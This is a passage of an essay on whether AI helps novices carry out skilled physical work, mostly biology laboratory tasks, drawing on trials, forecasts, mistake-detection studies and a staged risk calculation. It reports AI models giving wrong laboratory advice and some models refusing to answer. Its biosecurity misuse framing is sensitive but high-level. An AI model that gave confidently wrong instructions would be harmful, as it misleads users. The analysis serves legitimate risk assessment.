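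Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that people who count on inexperience to prevent misuse lump easy and hard skills together. They estimate that learning basic manual techniques takes days with supervision or weeks without it, learning to follow a long procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and that thousands of high-school and university students do practical biology in competitions.

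Those students mostly had teachers, so their numbers don't show what people can learn alone. The trial does, but it supports only part of the argument. Without AI, 78% of participants learned to measure liquids accurately and 55% to grow cells, but only 12% produced the virus. These rates don't reflect difficulty alone, because participants could try to produce the virus only after they had grown cells, which left less time for it. Still, "basic laboratory skill" covers tasks with very different success rates.

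The internet group also had access to demonstrations. In exit surveys, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI group's votes may have been split among several models, and its members spent more time with AI than with any one website. Even so, people who could ask a leading AI model anything still found videos especially useful. Harry Collins's Glasgow physicists didn't learn how much grease to put on a thread until a visitor from Moscow showed them, but common laboratory techniques have usually been filmed. An AI that could watch novices work might add something that a video can't, but these participants mostly typed questions and sometimes uploaded photographs.

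Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had. Heavy users of AI didn't clearly do better at growing cells than light users. The reasoning score was the only characteristic that clearly predicted success, and people who scored about 13 points higher had nearly double the odds of succeeding.

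### Wrong advice

AI models often gave wrong answers about assembling DNA. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner than people without it, but asked for the right materials at about the same rate. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not have known enough to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to ask a useful follow-up question. This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it directly.

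In November 2026, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, found that many failures that seemed to come from poor hands-on skill had started as planning mistakes.

Sixty people with AI requested materials for assembling DNA, and 12 succeeded. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method, which leaves 29 whose plan could have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 of the requests as correct, so most people seemed to have known what to do but been unable to do it. However, many had asked for several possible sets of pieces, only some of which were right.

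12 / 29 = 41%

Of the 48 people who tried this task and failed, 31 therefore had a plan that could not have succeeded however skilfully they carried it out. A correct plan would have given them a chance. Much like the builders of the Flying Flea, they were working from a flawed plan, but in their case somebody already knew the right answer.

The laboratory checked participants' products and returned the results within a day, so novices could quickly learn that an attempt had failed. This feedback evidently wasn't enough for most of them to correct their mistakes.

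If better advice had led all 60 to use a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% in the internet group. That is a risk ratio of roughly 1.8. This estimate may be too high, because people who found the right plan were probably more capable in other ways. It could also be too low, because an AI that gave better advice about the plan might also have given better advice at the bench.

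However, correct plans for this task would not have changed the main result much. Only 14 people with AI produced the virus, so at most 18% of the group would have completed the core sequence even if all 14 had also assembled the DNA. The trial gives some support to both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. Bad advice explains many of the failures, but 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan also failed.

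### Ten people at Los Alamos

The trial in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* was much smaller. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with experience in this kind of work, tried to get harmless bacteria to make a particular protein. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an AI model from late 2024, and five had only the internet. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try again.

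Three of the five people with AI passed every step on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who used the internet without AI. After two attempts, four people in the AI group and three in the internet group had passed every step. The researchers then tested the samples and found the protein in only three from the AI group and two from the internet group. One person in each group had passed every step but had no detectable product.

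We can't tell from these numbers whether AI helped. With five people in each group, even five successes with AI and two without would be weak evidence, because if AI made no difference, seven successes would split that favourably by chance about one time in twelve. Experts also gave hints to people who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference.

The observations are more useful than the score. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1, which gave written answers, seemed to solve this, but the answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. The researchers concluded that such trials should concentrate on how AI helps or misleads people instead of on statistical significance. The reanalysis of the larger trial partly supports this, since the notebooks explained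 the DNA assembly result much better than a significance test could. But without a large randomised comparison, nobody can tell whether the help outweighs the mistakes.

### What experts expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to forecast the result of the larger trial. They were 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it. This implied gain of 15 percentage points is well outside the trial's confidence interval.

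The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The people who knew the work best thought it would be easiest for beginners. Perhaps they had forgotten how much they once had to learn, just as laser builders didn't notice which of their habits mattered.

The virologists may have judged how much AI would help better than they judged how many novices would succeed. Their medians imply a risk ratio of about 1.3, close to the trial's pooled estimates, while the superforecasters' medians imply 2. With only 17 virologists, the closer match could easily be luck. The comparison shows that forecasters can disagree greatly about how many people will succeed without disagreeing much about AI's effect.

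Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates of the chance that people would cause a very damaging disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, while 30 left theirs unchanged and nine raised theirs. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which seems a reasonable response to one trial with nine finishers.

### From written tests to the bench

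AI's performance on written tests was one reason to expect more from it. The AI group in the laboratory had access to OpenAI's o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to one of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives the top model's accuracy on that test as 43.8%, compared with 22.1% for the virologists.

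Even when a model scores well on a test, a beginner may not be able to get the same answers from it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, using eight sets of difficult biology problems done on a computer ("in silico"). They gave people up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models were from about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

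Novices without AI got about 5% of the answers right, and those with AI got more than 17%, about three and a half times as many. The paper describes the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, because the interval given for it (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio. On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

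Ten people without a science background answered all the questions in six of the eight sets, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and could program, did the longer computer tasks. The main result therefore relies on many answers from relatively few people. Still, the gains on most sets were so large that chance is unlikely to explain them.

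*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* infers that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. This difference depends partly on how one measures uplift, because the table's figures for written tests are shares of answers, while those for the laboratory are shares of people.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain in points | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
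| Computer-based tests | about 5% | over 17% | about 12 | about 3.5 | 4.16 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | about 14 | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| Core laboratory sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 | 0.8 |

In percentage points, AI appeared to help as much with growing cells as it did with the computer-based tests. The risk ratio was much smaller because 55% of people could already grow cells without AI, and that rate can't rise three and a half times. The core sequence is a better comparison, since its baseline was also low enough to allow a large increase. The laboratory trial found no sign of the gain that Zhang and colleagues measured on that sort of baseline, although the trial was too small to rule out a moderate one.

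The written questions also left the novices less to work out, because an expert had already identified the problem and described it in the right technical terms. A novice could copy the question into a chatbot. At the bench, a novice sees a cloudy liquid or an unexpected number and has to work out what to ask. Hong and colleagues make a similar point about tests that experts write, and it applies even when novices take them.

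Novices who could use AI also scored lower than the best AI model alone on one set of molecular biology questions, 25% compared with 49%. They may have trusted wrong answers, rejected right ones or asked poor questions. Testing a model by itself can therefore overstate how much it helps a beginner, even before any lab work begins.

In one set, AI gave no benefit. People scored 58% without it and 53% with it on a long virology problem. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the main scientific paper on the subject, and they suspect, plausibly, that this removed most of AI's advantage. The result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

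### Developers' tests of written plans

AI developers have run written tests in which people draw up a biological plan and experts grade it. In 2024, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With GPT-4, the biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant. If anything, the biologists' larger gain goes against the idea that half-trained people benefit most from instructions.

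Later models gave clearer gains. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift in its own trials of Claude 4, and that this contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They note that earlier trials of this kind had as few as 8 to 10 participants. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates earned an average of 64% of the available marks with AI and 37% with the internet alone. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

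These trials are useful to a developer who needs an answer before releasing a model. They also cover people with more training than the novices at Active Site or Los Alamos, which probably makes it easier for them to spot bad advice. But they measure only whether participants can produce a plausible plan. The notebooks from the larger trial give a rough idea, for one task, of how often beginners succeed with such a plan. Of those who had a workable plan, 41% succeeded when given a supplied laboratory and several weeks.

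### Newer models

No physical trial of late-2026 models appears to be public, so the evidence comes from older models. Even during the eight-week Cambridge trial, companies released four new frontier models, according to METR. GPT-5 became available to participants after six weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end.

The best reason to expect more uplift today is that Rodriguez and colleagues found 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes in the old transcripts. Newer models also cope better with the badly written questions that beginners tend to ask. Many people in the trial failed because the older models had these weaknesses, but the comparison can't show how many of them would have succeeded at the bench with better answers.

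Recent written tests suggest that models are still uneven at laboratory judgement. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records that real laboratories had when they decided which experiment to run next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The test had only 20 tasks, all from professional research, and a novice repeating an established procedure would seldom face such open-ended choices. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a test closer to a novice's needs, with 100 routine problems in interpreting raw laboratory data, but neither test had a person carry out the laboratory work.

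A new trial would be slow but not especially expensive by the AI industry's standards. The Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to organise and run. The senior author who wrote for METR wants a trial about every six months, with written tests to cover the models released in between. He also warns that trials can underestimate what AI makes possible, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the failure.

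After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of people with AI would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. These forecasts are cautious. In a group of 77, two more finishers than last time would exceed the 2026 forecast.

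## AI that answers questions and watches the work

Unlike the Flying Flea's builders, the novices in these trials could tell an adviser what had happened when an attempt failed and ask what to try next. A written plan is the same for everyone, but an AI can use what a user reports after each attempt to diagnose the problem and suggest what to try next.

### Where the advice breaks down

Suppose an amateur has hung the cabin door of a small aeroplane, and one corner sticks out by a few millimetres. The manual says only that the door should sit flush. An AI could ask whether the corner still sticks out with the latch undone, and whether the gap is even along the hinge. The answers might show whether the hinge is misplaced, the door is warped or the frame is twisted, which each need a different repair.

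The builder may never notice the fault, because the latch pulls the corner in and the door looks fine when it's shut. Or he may notice it but write only that the door doesn't fit, which could describe any of the three faults. If the AI then tells him to sand the door's edge when the fault is a misplaced hinge, he may not know enough to object, and he can't put back what he sands off. Even with the right advice, he has to move a hinge two millimetres without spoiling the holes.

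Let n be the chance that he notices the problem, d the chance that he describes it well enough, a the chance that he ends up with the right advice, and h the chance that his hands can carry it out. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps went well, then

chance that one round fixes the problem = n × d × a × h

With an invented 80% for each, the chance is 41%. An AI whose advice was always right would raise it only to 51%, although a good adviser can also raise d by asking better questions. Trying again helps more. At 41% a round, three rounds would fix the problem 79% of the time. But that treats every round as a fresh chance, and a builder who overlooked the corner on Monday will probably overlook it on Tuesday. (He may also run out of doors.)

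*Beyond the Desk* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports all of these difficulties from interviews with 12 scientists who work with their hands, including neuroscientists, fusion researchers and a biochemist. Some had found AI useful for practical jobs outside their training. A primate researcher used ChatGPT's voice mode while building an apparatus from acrylic, wood and epoxy, asking it questions such as which blade to use. A psychologist nearly cancelled a day of experiments over a faulty graphics card before ChatGPT took her through the possible causes.

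Unlike these two people, a robotics researcher at a remote field site couldn't put her question into words, because she had no way to explain to ChatGPT how her robot was moving. She told the interviewers, "It's difficult to use my words."

Others couldn't or wouldn't use an AI where they worked. One fusion laboratory bans phones, laptops and even paper notebooks to prevent contamination. The biochemist works in gloves that may have cells on them, so she follows a laminated protocol that she can spray clean. A neuroscientist was unwilling to trust AI advice during surgery on a rat, because one mistake could waste ten hours of operating and months of training the animal.

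Twelve interviews can't show how often AI advice fails. The researchers didn't watch anyone at work, and some participants had hardly tried AI for physical tasks. The interviews are better evidence of why skilled people don't ask AI for advice than of what would happen if they did.

A photograph can replace a description, but the user has to know what to photograph. In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), blind people tried to assemble, operate and repair products with AI-rewritten instructions, and their task accuracy stayed below 50%. Pop-up advertisements in an online manual caused some of the errors. Some apps also showed that a picture was cut off but not how to move the camera, so users had to guess. A sighted novice can see how to frame the picture, but he may not know which part of the door to photograph.

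People did much better on an easier job. In *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026), an AI agent talked 20 people through a short repair with crocodile clips, and 19 of them completed it. The conversations averaged about 20 turns, but some were much longer. A lamp showed whether the repair had worked, so nobody had to judge the result. The completion rate doesn't show how much the agent helped, because most people might also have managed with a printed sheet.

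### Explaining experts better than they explain themselves

An AI trained on documents may not know an answer that no expert wrote down. One solution is to let the AI study what experts do instead of asking them to explain it. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with maths tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*.

Cho and colleagues used real tutoring conversations that each ended with a mistake by a child in first to fifth grade. An earlier team had collected a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply to each mistake. It had also interviewed four experts and condensed their explanations into a three-step guide: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho's team gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. It produced an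 eight-step guide.

They then randomly assigned people who had never tutored maths to five groups, of 85 to 99 people each after exclusions. Four groups read a guide and the fifth didn't. Everyone saw the same three examples of expert replies and then replied to five children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' average score fell below the experts'.

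| Guide | Gap between experts and novices |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by AI without seeing the conversations | 0.48 |
| Written by AI from the conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| Experts' own account, from interviews | 0.43 |
| Written by AI from the conversations, any length | −0.09 |

The novices given the last guide scored about the same as the experts. They scored 0.52 points higher than the novices given the experts' own account, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The AI had to see the experts' behaviour to achieve this, since the guide it wrote from general knowledge was no better than the experts' account.

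About four fifths of the advantage came from a more caring tone. Novices with the AI's guide scored 0.82 points higher for caring than those with the experts' account, but there was no clear difference in usefulness, and the overall score averages the two. The AI's guide included an instruction to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60% of the replies from that group opened with something like "Good try".

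The experts' guide also mentioned encouragement, but only as one of about ten strategies. Like Ryle's chess player, the novices knew the maxims but not which one to use. The AI had picked out a habit the experts hadn't stressed and turned it into an instruction anyone can follow immediately. In Collins's terms this is relational knowledge, the easiest kind to pass on.

The scoring is a weakness because the same model wrote the guides and marked the replies. Cho and colleagues checked the scores by asking eight experienced tutors to rate 40 replies. The tutors' rankings agreed fairly well with the AI's overall (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well for usefulness (0.54). The study tested tutoring only in writing, and nobody measured whether a child learned anything.

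Much of tutoring, like much of workshop skill, is recognition, such as seeing whether a child has guessed or has misunderstood the question. But the experts in this study worked entirely in text, so the AI could read everything they did, and the novices could imitate it by typing. By contrast, a transcript of a welder's working day would leave out most of the welder's skill.

### Cameras in the laboratory

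To study manual experts in the same way, an AI needs a record of what their hands do. Biologists have shared films of experiments through the journal JoVE since 2006, and have posted and discussed their procedures on the website Protocols.io since 2014. The novices in the Cambridge trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But whoever makes a film has to decide what to show, and may not know which details matter.

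Transfyr, a start-up that emerged in August 2026 with $25 million in funding, tries to record everything that happens in its laboratory. The New York Times (2026) described the laboratory, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where most of the scientists wear small cameras on headbands and three more cameras look down on each workstation. The scientists narrate their work into microphones. The system also collects data from the equipment and tracks the batch numbers of the gloves, in case fumes from the gloves affect an experiment. AI models identify the objects and actions in the video and write a description of every few seconds.

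The system's best discovery so far concerns Charlie Low, a technician known for getting experiments to work. The cameras showed that, while extracting RNA from cells, she let one reaction run a third longer than the protocol specified, which improved the result. She had been starting her timer after the reaction began instead of before, without realising it.

This is a clear case of what Collins called unrecognised knowledge, like the short lead in the TEA laser. Interviewing Low would not have revealed it, because she thought she was following the protocol. Because the cameras caught it, anyone could add it to the instructions in one sentence.

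One example doesn't show how often this will happen, especially an example supplied by the company selling the system. Brian Nosek, who studies replication at the University of Virginia, liked the attempt to record every detail but wanted proof that it improves science. He suggested taking 50 laboratories, tracking half of their experiments and comparing the progress.

His caution is sensible because a system that records everything will find many differences that don't matter. If it compares 1,000 irrelevant details between good and bad runs and applies the usual 5% cut-off to each, about 50 of them will seem important by chance. Someone then has to test those differences in new experiments.

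Harry Collins was optimistic about Transfyr because it works in molecular biology, where scientists have already solved many of the basic mysteries. He told the newspaper that it's "not a silver bullet", and doubted that it would reveal much in fields where researchers agree on less.

Cameras also miss what a person can feel but not see. A recording would probably have shown the Glasgow physicists that Checkhov ran his thread behind his ear, but not how firmly to tighten the clamp. Hou and colleagues give the example of fusion fuel capsules, which can feel right or wrong to someone handling them with precision tools.

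### An assistant that watches

Cameras can watch both experts and novices. Watching novices could help where a chatbot is weakest, since people often don't know what to ask, or even that anything is wrong. *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of furniture assembly, where an assistant in smart glasses would notice a missed step and alert the user before they built on top of it.

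AI is fairly good at finding mistakes in a finished recording. Ozsoy, Doorenbos and colleagues (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection*, gave a general video model a list of recipe steps and a film of someone cooking. They scored it with F1, which combines two figures:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of alarms that are correct, and R is the share of mistakes that the model finds. A perfect score is 1. On one set of cooking videos, the model averaged 0.41 without any training on those recipes, slightly ahead of the best specialised system at 0.39. That is an impressive result without such training, but the model is not reliable enough to use as a safeguard.

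A live assistant has a harder task because it can't see what happens next and must avoid interrupting too often. In *PROVIA*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how many mistakes their detector found when they limited its false alarms. They compared it with simple rules that don't use the video, only the elapsed time, the step number, or how often people had gone wrong at that step in earlier recordings.

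| Task | Detector, one false alarm per 10 minutes | Best blind rule | Detector, one false alarm per minute | Best blind rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 15.4% | 10.2% | 83.9% | 82.6% |
| Mixed everyday tasks | 3.4% | 1.8% | 21.0% | 13.9% |
| Assembly | 9.8% | 29.4% | 66.7% | 88.2% |

The detector finds most cooking mistakes when allowed one false alarm a minute, but so does a rule that only counts steps. With fewer false alarms, it beats the blind rules at cooking and mixed tasks but still misses at least 84% of the mistakes. The assembly result is less informative because the test recordings contained only 17 mistakes. One false alarm every ten minutes would add up to about 12,000 over the 2,000 hours of a typical aircraft build.

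Other published scores for live assistants may also depend more on timing than on vision. Chen (2026), in *Speak When You See It*, tested a timer that raises an alarm 25 seconds into every step, whatever the person is doing. On one benchmark, the timer scored an F1 of 0.373 for detecting mistakes, compared with 0.27 for the best published AI system. The timer does well because the scoring accepts an alarm up to 15 seconds early or late, and the recorded mistakes cluster at the ends of steps.

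Wen and colleagues' detector is small and specialised. Chen tested twelve general models on a cooking benchmark, including the large Qwen3.8-Max, and a blind rule matched or beat every one, though he tuned the blind rules on the test itself, which favours them. Qwen3.8-Max and a much smaller model each raised false alarms on more than half of the steps that people had done correctly.

Better training helped a good deal. Chen trained the small model on pairs of moments from the same recording, equally far into a step, so that it couldn't tell them apart by elapsed time. Afterwards it could distinguish a finished step from an unfinished one in at least 90% of pairs. It was worse at detecting mistakes, choosing correctly in about 76% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. These models are improving quickly, but they detect finished steps more reliably than mistakes.

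In their survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video*, Zamani and Ziaeetabar (2026) similarly conclude that current models identify objects more reliably than they interpret actions or intentions. An assistant might therefore recognise the door and the hinge without seeing that the builder is forcing the latch.

Helping with everyday tasks is no easier for AI. *Omni-Life* (Hong, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve set-ups of real-time assistants on 400 short videos, 290 of which required the assistant to say something. The best set-up handled 13 of those 290 completely correctly. Reminding the models of their task raised the share of events they caught by up to 17 percentage points, but it also added almost five unwanted remarks for each minute they should have kept quiet.

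### From catching a mistake to doing the job

Even a perfect error detector wouldn't make its user competent, because a builder who hears that his door is crooked still has to straighten it. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, recommends judging assistants by how long the work takes, how much of it people have to redo and how often they get it right first time.

*A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (2026), one of the few direct tests, found no clear benefit by those measures. Eight people with no assembly experience put together and dismantled a pneumatic piston 70 times in total while an overhead camera tracked their hands. In some trials they saw full guidance, with written steps, a video of an expert and a marker showing where each part should go, while in others they saw less, or only whether they had passed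 each stage.

People moved more smoothly with full guidance, but there was no evidence that they worked faster or failed fewer stages. They failed 11 stages with full guidance, nine with partial guidance and nine with none. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The job may also have been too easy to show one, because people failed only about 4% of the stages.

Constant guidance might even slow learning. An old hypothesis about motor skills holds that frequent feedback improves performance during practice but can make people perform worse once it stops, because they rely on it instead of learning to judge the task themselves. The piston study didn't test this, but five of its eight participants thought partial guidance was best for learning, and only one wanted full guidance for daily work.

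Medicine has much stronger evidence that live guidance can help a novice do skilled manual work. To scan a heart with ultrasound, the operator presses a probe against the patient's chest and tilts it until the right view appears. In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, 240 patients each had one scan from an expert and one from a novice who followed live AI guidance. Five cardiologists assessed the scans without knowing who had made them and found no significant difference on the main measures. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an earlier study in which eight nurses new to ultrasound took a short course and then scanned 240 patients with AI guidance. Their scans were good enough to judge the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber 98.8% of the time.

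This works because the software handles most of the steps in getting advice. It receives the image directly from the probe, so the novice doesn't have to notice a fault or describe it. It can recognize the right view, and it suggests small movements that the novice can try and undo within seconds. Some systems also start recording automatically.

Results outside these trials are less consistent. *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* reports that users in rural and remote communities got diagnostic images in 72% of attempts at one view of the heart and 55% at another. They did better from their 11th scan onwards, so the software hadn't removed the need for practice. In *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice Users*, Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026) found that AI improved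 images for doctors with some experience but not for novices. In *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant*, a study of abdominal scans, novices took a median of 85 seconds with AI and 53 without it, and their images were no better. The last two studies looked for an immediate effect, whereas the nurses had taken a course first.

Surgical simulators give the AI similarly good information. In *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, 97 medical trainees practised removing simulated brain tumours. Those who got live AI feedback had a higher combined performance score than those who got none. Experts who didn't know how each trainee had been taught rated the AI-taught and human-taught groups about the same. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*,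 a review, found weak evidence of a small advantage for AI over human teaching in the ratings. It also found that AI tutoring added to trainees' mental load.

These trials are good evidence that AI can teach some manual skills. But each system covers one well-understood task, and its makers needed a suitable sensor and a clear standard of good performance. Few people would develop such a system for the door of one home-made aeroplane, so its builder would have to rely on a general assistant and a camera.

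### Letting a machine do it

A machine can sometimes do the delicate part of the work, as the punch press does for aircraft kits. An AI that can control laboratory robots could do more of it, because it would carry out its own instructions.

Such robots are now uncommon in ordinary laboratories. Hou and colleagues note that robotic arms for handling liquids are expensive and inflexible, so they are mostly found at large industrial sites, while academic scientists do the same work by hand. One scientist they interviewed said his workplace had considered automating a single delicate job, placing tiny lab-grown tissues under a microscope, but decided that a person would be quicker and more reliable.

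The scientist explained that something is always going wrong. A person who drops a pipette puts down whatever he is holding, gets another pipette, and considers whether his gloves are still clean. A robot needs a way to handle each of these small accidents. Building in those responses can be worthwhile for a task repeated thousands of times, but his laboratory does some tasks only once.

Automation also replaces one kind of skill with another, because someone has to choose the machine, install it, set it up for the task and notice when its output is wrong. An AI could help with much of this, but its advice would still depend on the novice's reports, and a novice may not recognise a badly adjusted machine any more than a badly hung door.

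The alternative is to pay a company that already has the equipment and staff. This is convenient for a hobbyist, but it exposes a harmful order to people who can ask what it is for and refuse it. How much protection this gives depends on whether suppliers check orders, and it will shrink if capable machines become cheap enough to own.

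## How to estimate uplift from an AI-written plan

An AI can improve an amateur's aircraft drawings without making the engine any cheaper or the riveting any neater. To estimate how much a better plan raises the chance of a working aircraft, it helps to split the project into stages and ask how likely a builder is to get through each one. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set out this kind of calculation for the misuse of AI. If a project has n stages, then

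chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of passing that stage for someone who has already passed the earlier ones. For example, the p for flight tests is the share of *finished* aircraft that pass them, which is much higher than the share of all projects started that pass them.

### Four stages of an aircraft

Here is the calculation for an amateur-built aircraft, with invented numbers.

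| Stage | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Getting a workable plan | 0.5 |
| Getting the parts | 0.7 |
| Building the aircraft | 0.3 |
| Testing it and correcting its faults | 0.6 |

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.063

About 6 in 100 people who start the project end up with an aircraft that flies reliably. Suppose an AI raises the chance of getting a workable plan to 0.95 and changes nothing else.

0.95 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.120

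The success rate nearly doubles, from 6.3% to 12.0% (a risk ratio of 1.9), but 88 in 100 people still fail. A perfect plan would raise the rate only to 12.6%, exactly twice the original, because improving one stage can multiply the total by at most 1/p, where p is that stage's original chance of success. A better plan therefore makes a big difference only if bad plans were stopping many people.

A written test that graded only the plans would show a rise of 45 percentage points. The success rate rises by just 5.7 points, because only 12.6% of the people with a workable plan get through the other three stages:

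0.45 × 0.126 = 0.057

The risk ratio doesn't depend on the guesses about those three stages. If the chance of building the aircraft were really half as high, the risk ratio would still be 1.9, but the gain would fall to 2.8 points. The ratio is therefore easier to estimate than the gain, but it is less useful for predicting how many more people will succeed.

When there are many stages, small errors in the estimate for each one also have a large effect on the overall chance of success. Ten stages with a 90% chance each give a 35% chance of success, while ten with an 80% chance each give 11%. Listing enough stages can make any project look hopeless, especially if the estimator ignores that people who have passed nine are probably good at the work and likely to pass the tenth.

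### Second attempts and different builders

The calculation gives everyone one try at each stage, but a builder who ruins a wing can make another. If each try at the building stage has an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is

1 − 0.7³ = 0.66

Three tries with the original plan give an overall success rate of 13.8%, which is higher than one try with a perfect plan. Time, money and spare material could therefore matter more than the quality of the plan.

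But attempts are rarely independent. A 30% success rate could mean that every builder has a 30% chance each time, or that 30% of builders can do the work and the rest can't. In the second case, the success rate would still be 30% after three attempts. Real builders are presumably somewhere in between, and an adviser who explains what went wrong can make the next attempt less like the last. Each failed attempt also uses up parts, so the builder may have to go back a stage.

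Some stages offer more than one route. A builder who can't make a part may be able to buy it second-hand. If the two routes have chances a and b and are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Two independent routes with a 45% chance each would give the 0.7 in the table. Independence is again a generous assumption, since someone with no money may be unable to use either route.

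A less obvious problem is that an easier early stage changes who reaches the later ones. Suppose half of the people who start are experienced and half are beginners. Without AI, 80% of the experienced people get a workable plan, and 35% of those who reach the building stage complete it. For beginners, the figures are 20% and 10%. Half of all starters get a workable plan, as in the table, and four fifths of them are experienced. The chance of passing the building stage is therefore

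0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.30

Now an AI gives 95% of both groups a workable plan. Half of the people who reach the building stage are then beginners, so the chance of passing it falls to 22.5%, although nobody has become worse at building. The overall success rate is 9.0%, and the risk ratio is 1.4. The simple calculation overestimated these at 12.0% and 1.9 because it used a building rate that came mostly from experienced people.

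Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their version ignores links between stages and differences between kinds of people. Accounting for these would require many more numbers that nobody has measured.

The estimate can also be wrong in the other direction. An AI that writes a good plan may also help with testing, and a builder who understands the drawings may make fewer mistakes when working the metal. If the better plan came with a rise in the last stage from 0.6 to 0.7, the success rate would be 14.0%. A bad plan also doesn't always stop people at the first stage. The Flying Flea's builders passed every stage up to flying before they found out that their plan was bad.

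### When more people try

Success rates leave out the number of people who try. Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected harm from one kind of misuse as

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. An AI could change any of the three.

In the aircraft example, 100 attempts at a 6.3% success rate give about 6 successes. If a helpful AI raises the rate to 12.0% and also leads three times as many people to start, 300 attempts give about 36. The expected number of successes is then 5.7 times as high, although the success rate per attempt is only 1.9 times as high (the risk ratio).

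The newcomers may be less capable than the people who would have tried anyway, as seems to have happened with easier aircraft kits. If 12% of the original 100 and 5% of the 200 newcomers succeed, there are 22 successes and the overall rate is 7.3%. The number of successes would have more than tripled, but the AI's effect would look small judging by the overall rate alone.

Randomised trials can't measure whether AI-written plans lead more people to attempt a build, because the organisers decide how many people take part. Surveys or sales figures might show this for aircraft. Honest advice could also reduce the number of attempts, as it might have done for the BD-5.

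### An aircraft builder with a secret

The arithmetic in the aircraft example also applies to malicious builds, although the specific numbers don't. Whatever someone is building, a better plan can at most remove the failures that bad plans cause. Retries, the mix of people and the number of attempts also matter in both cases.

Hobbyists can ask for help openly, and their success rate without AI already includes the effect of that help. But they also need an aircraft that is safe to fly repeatedly, while an attacker may need only one success.

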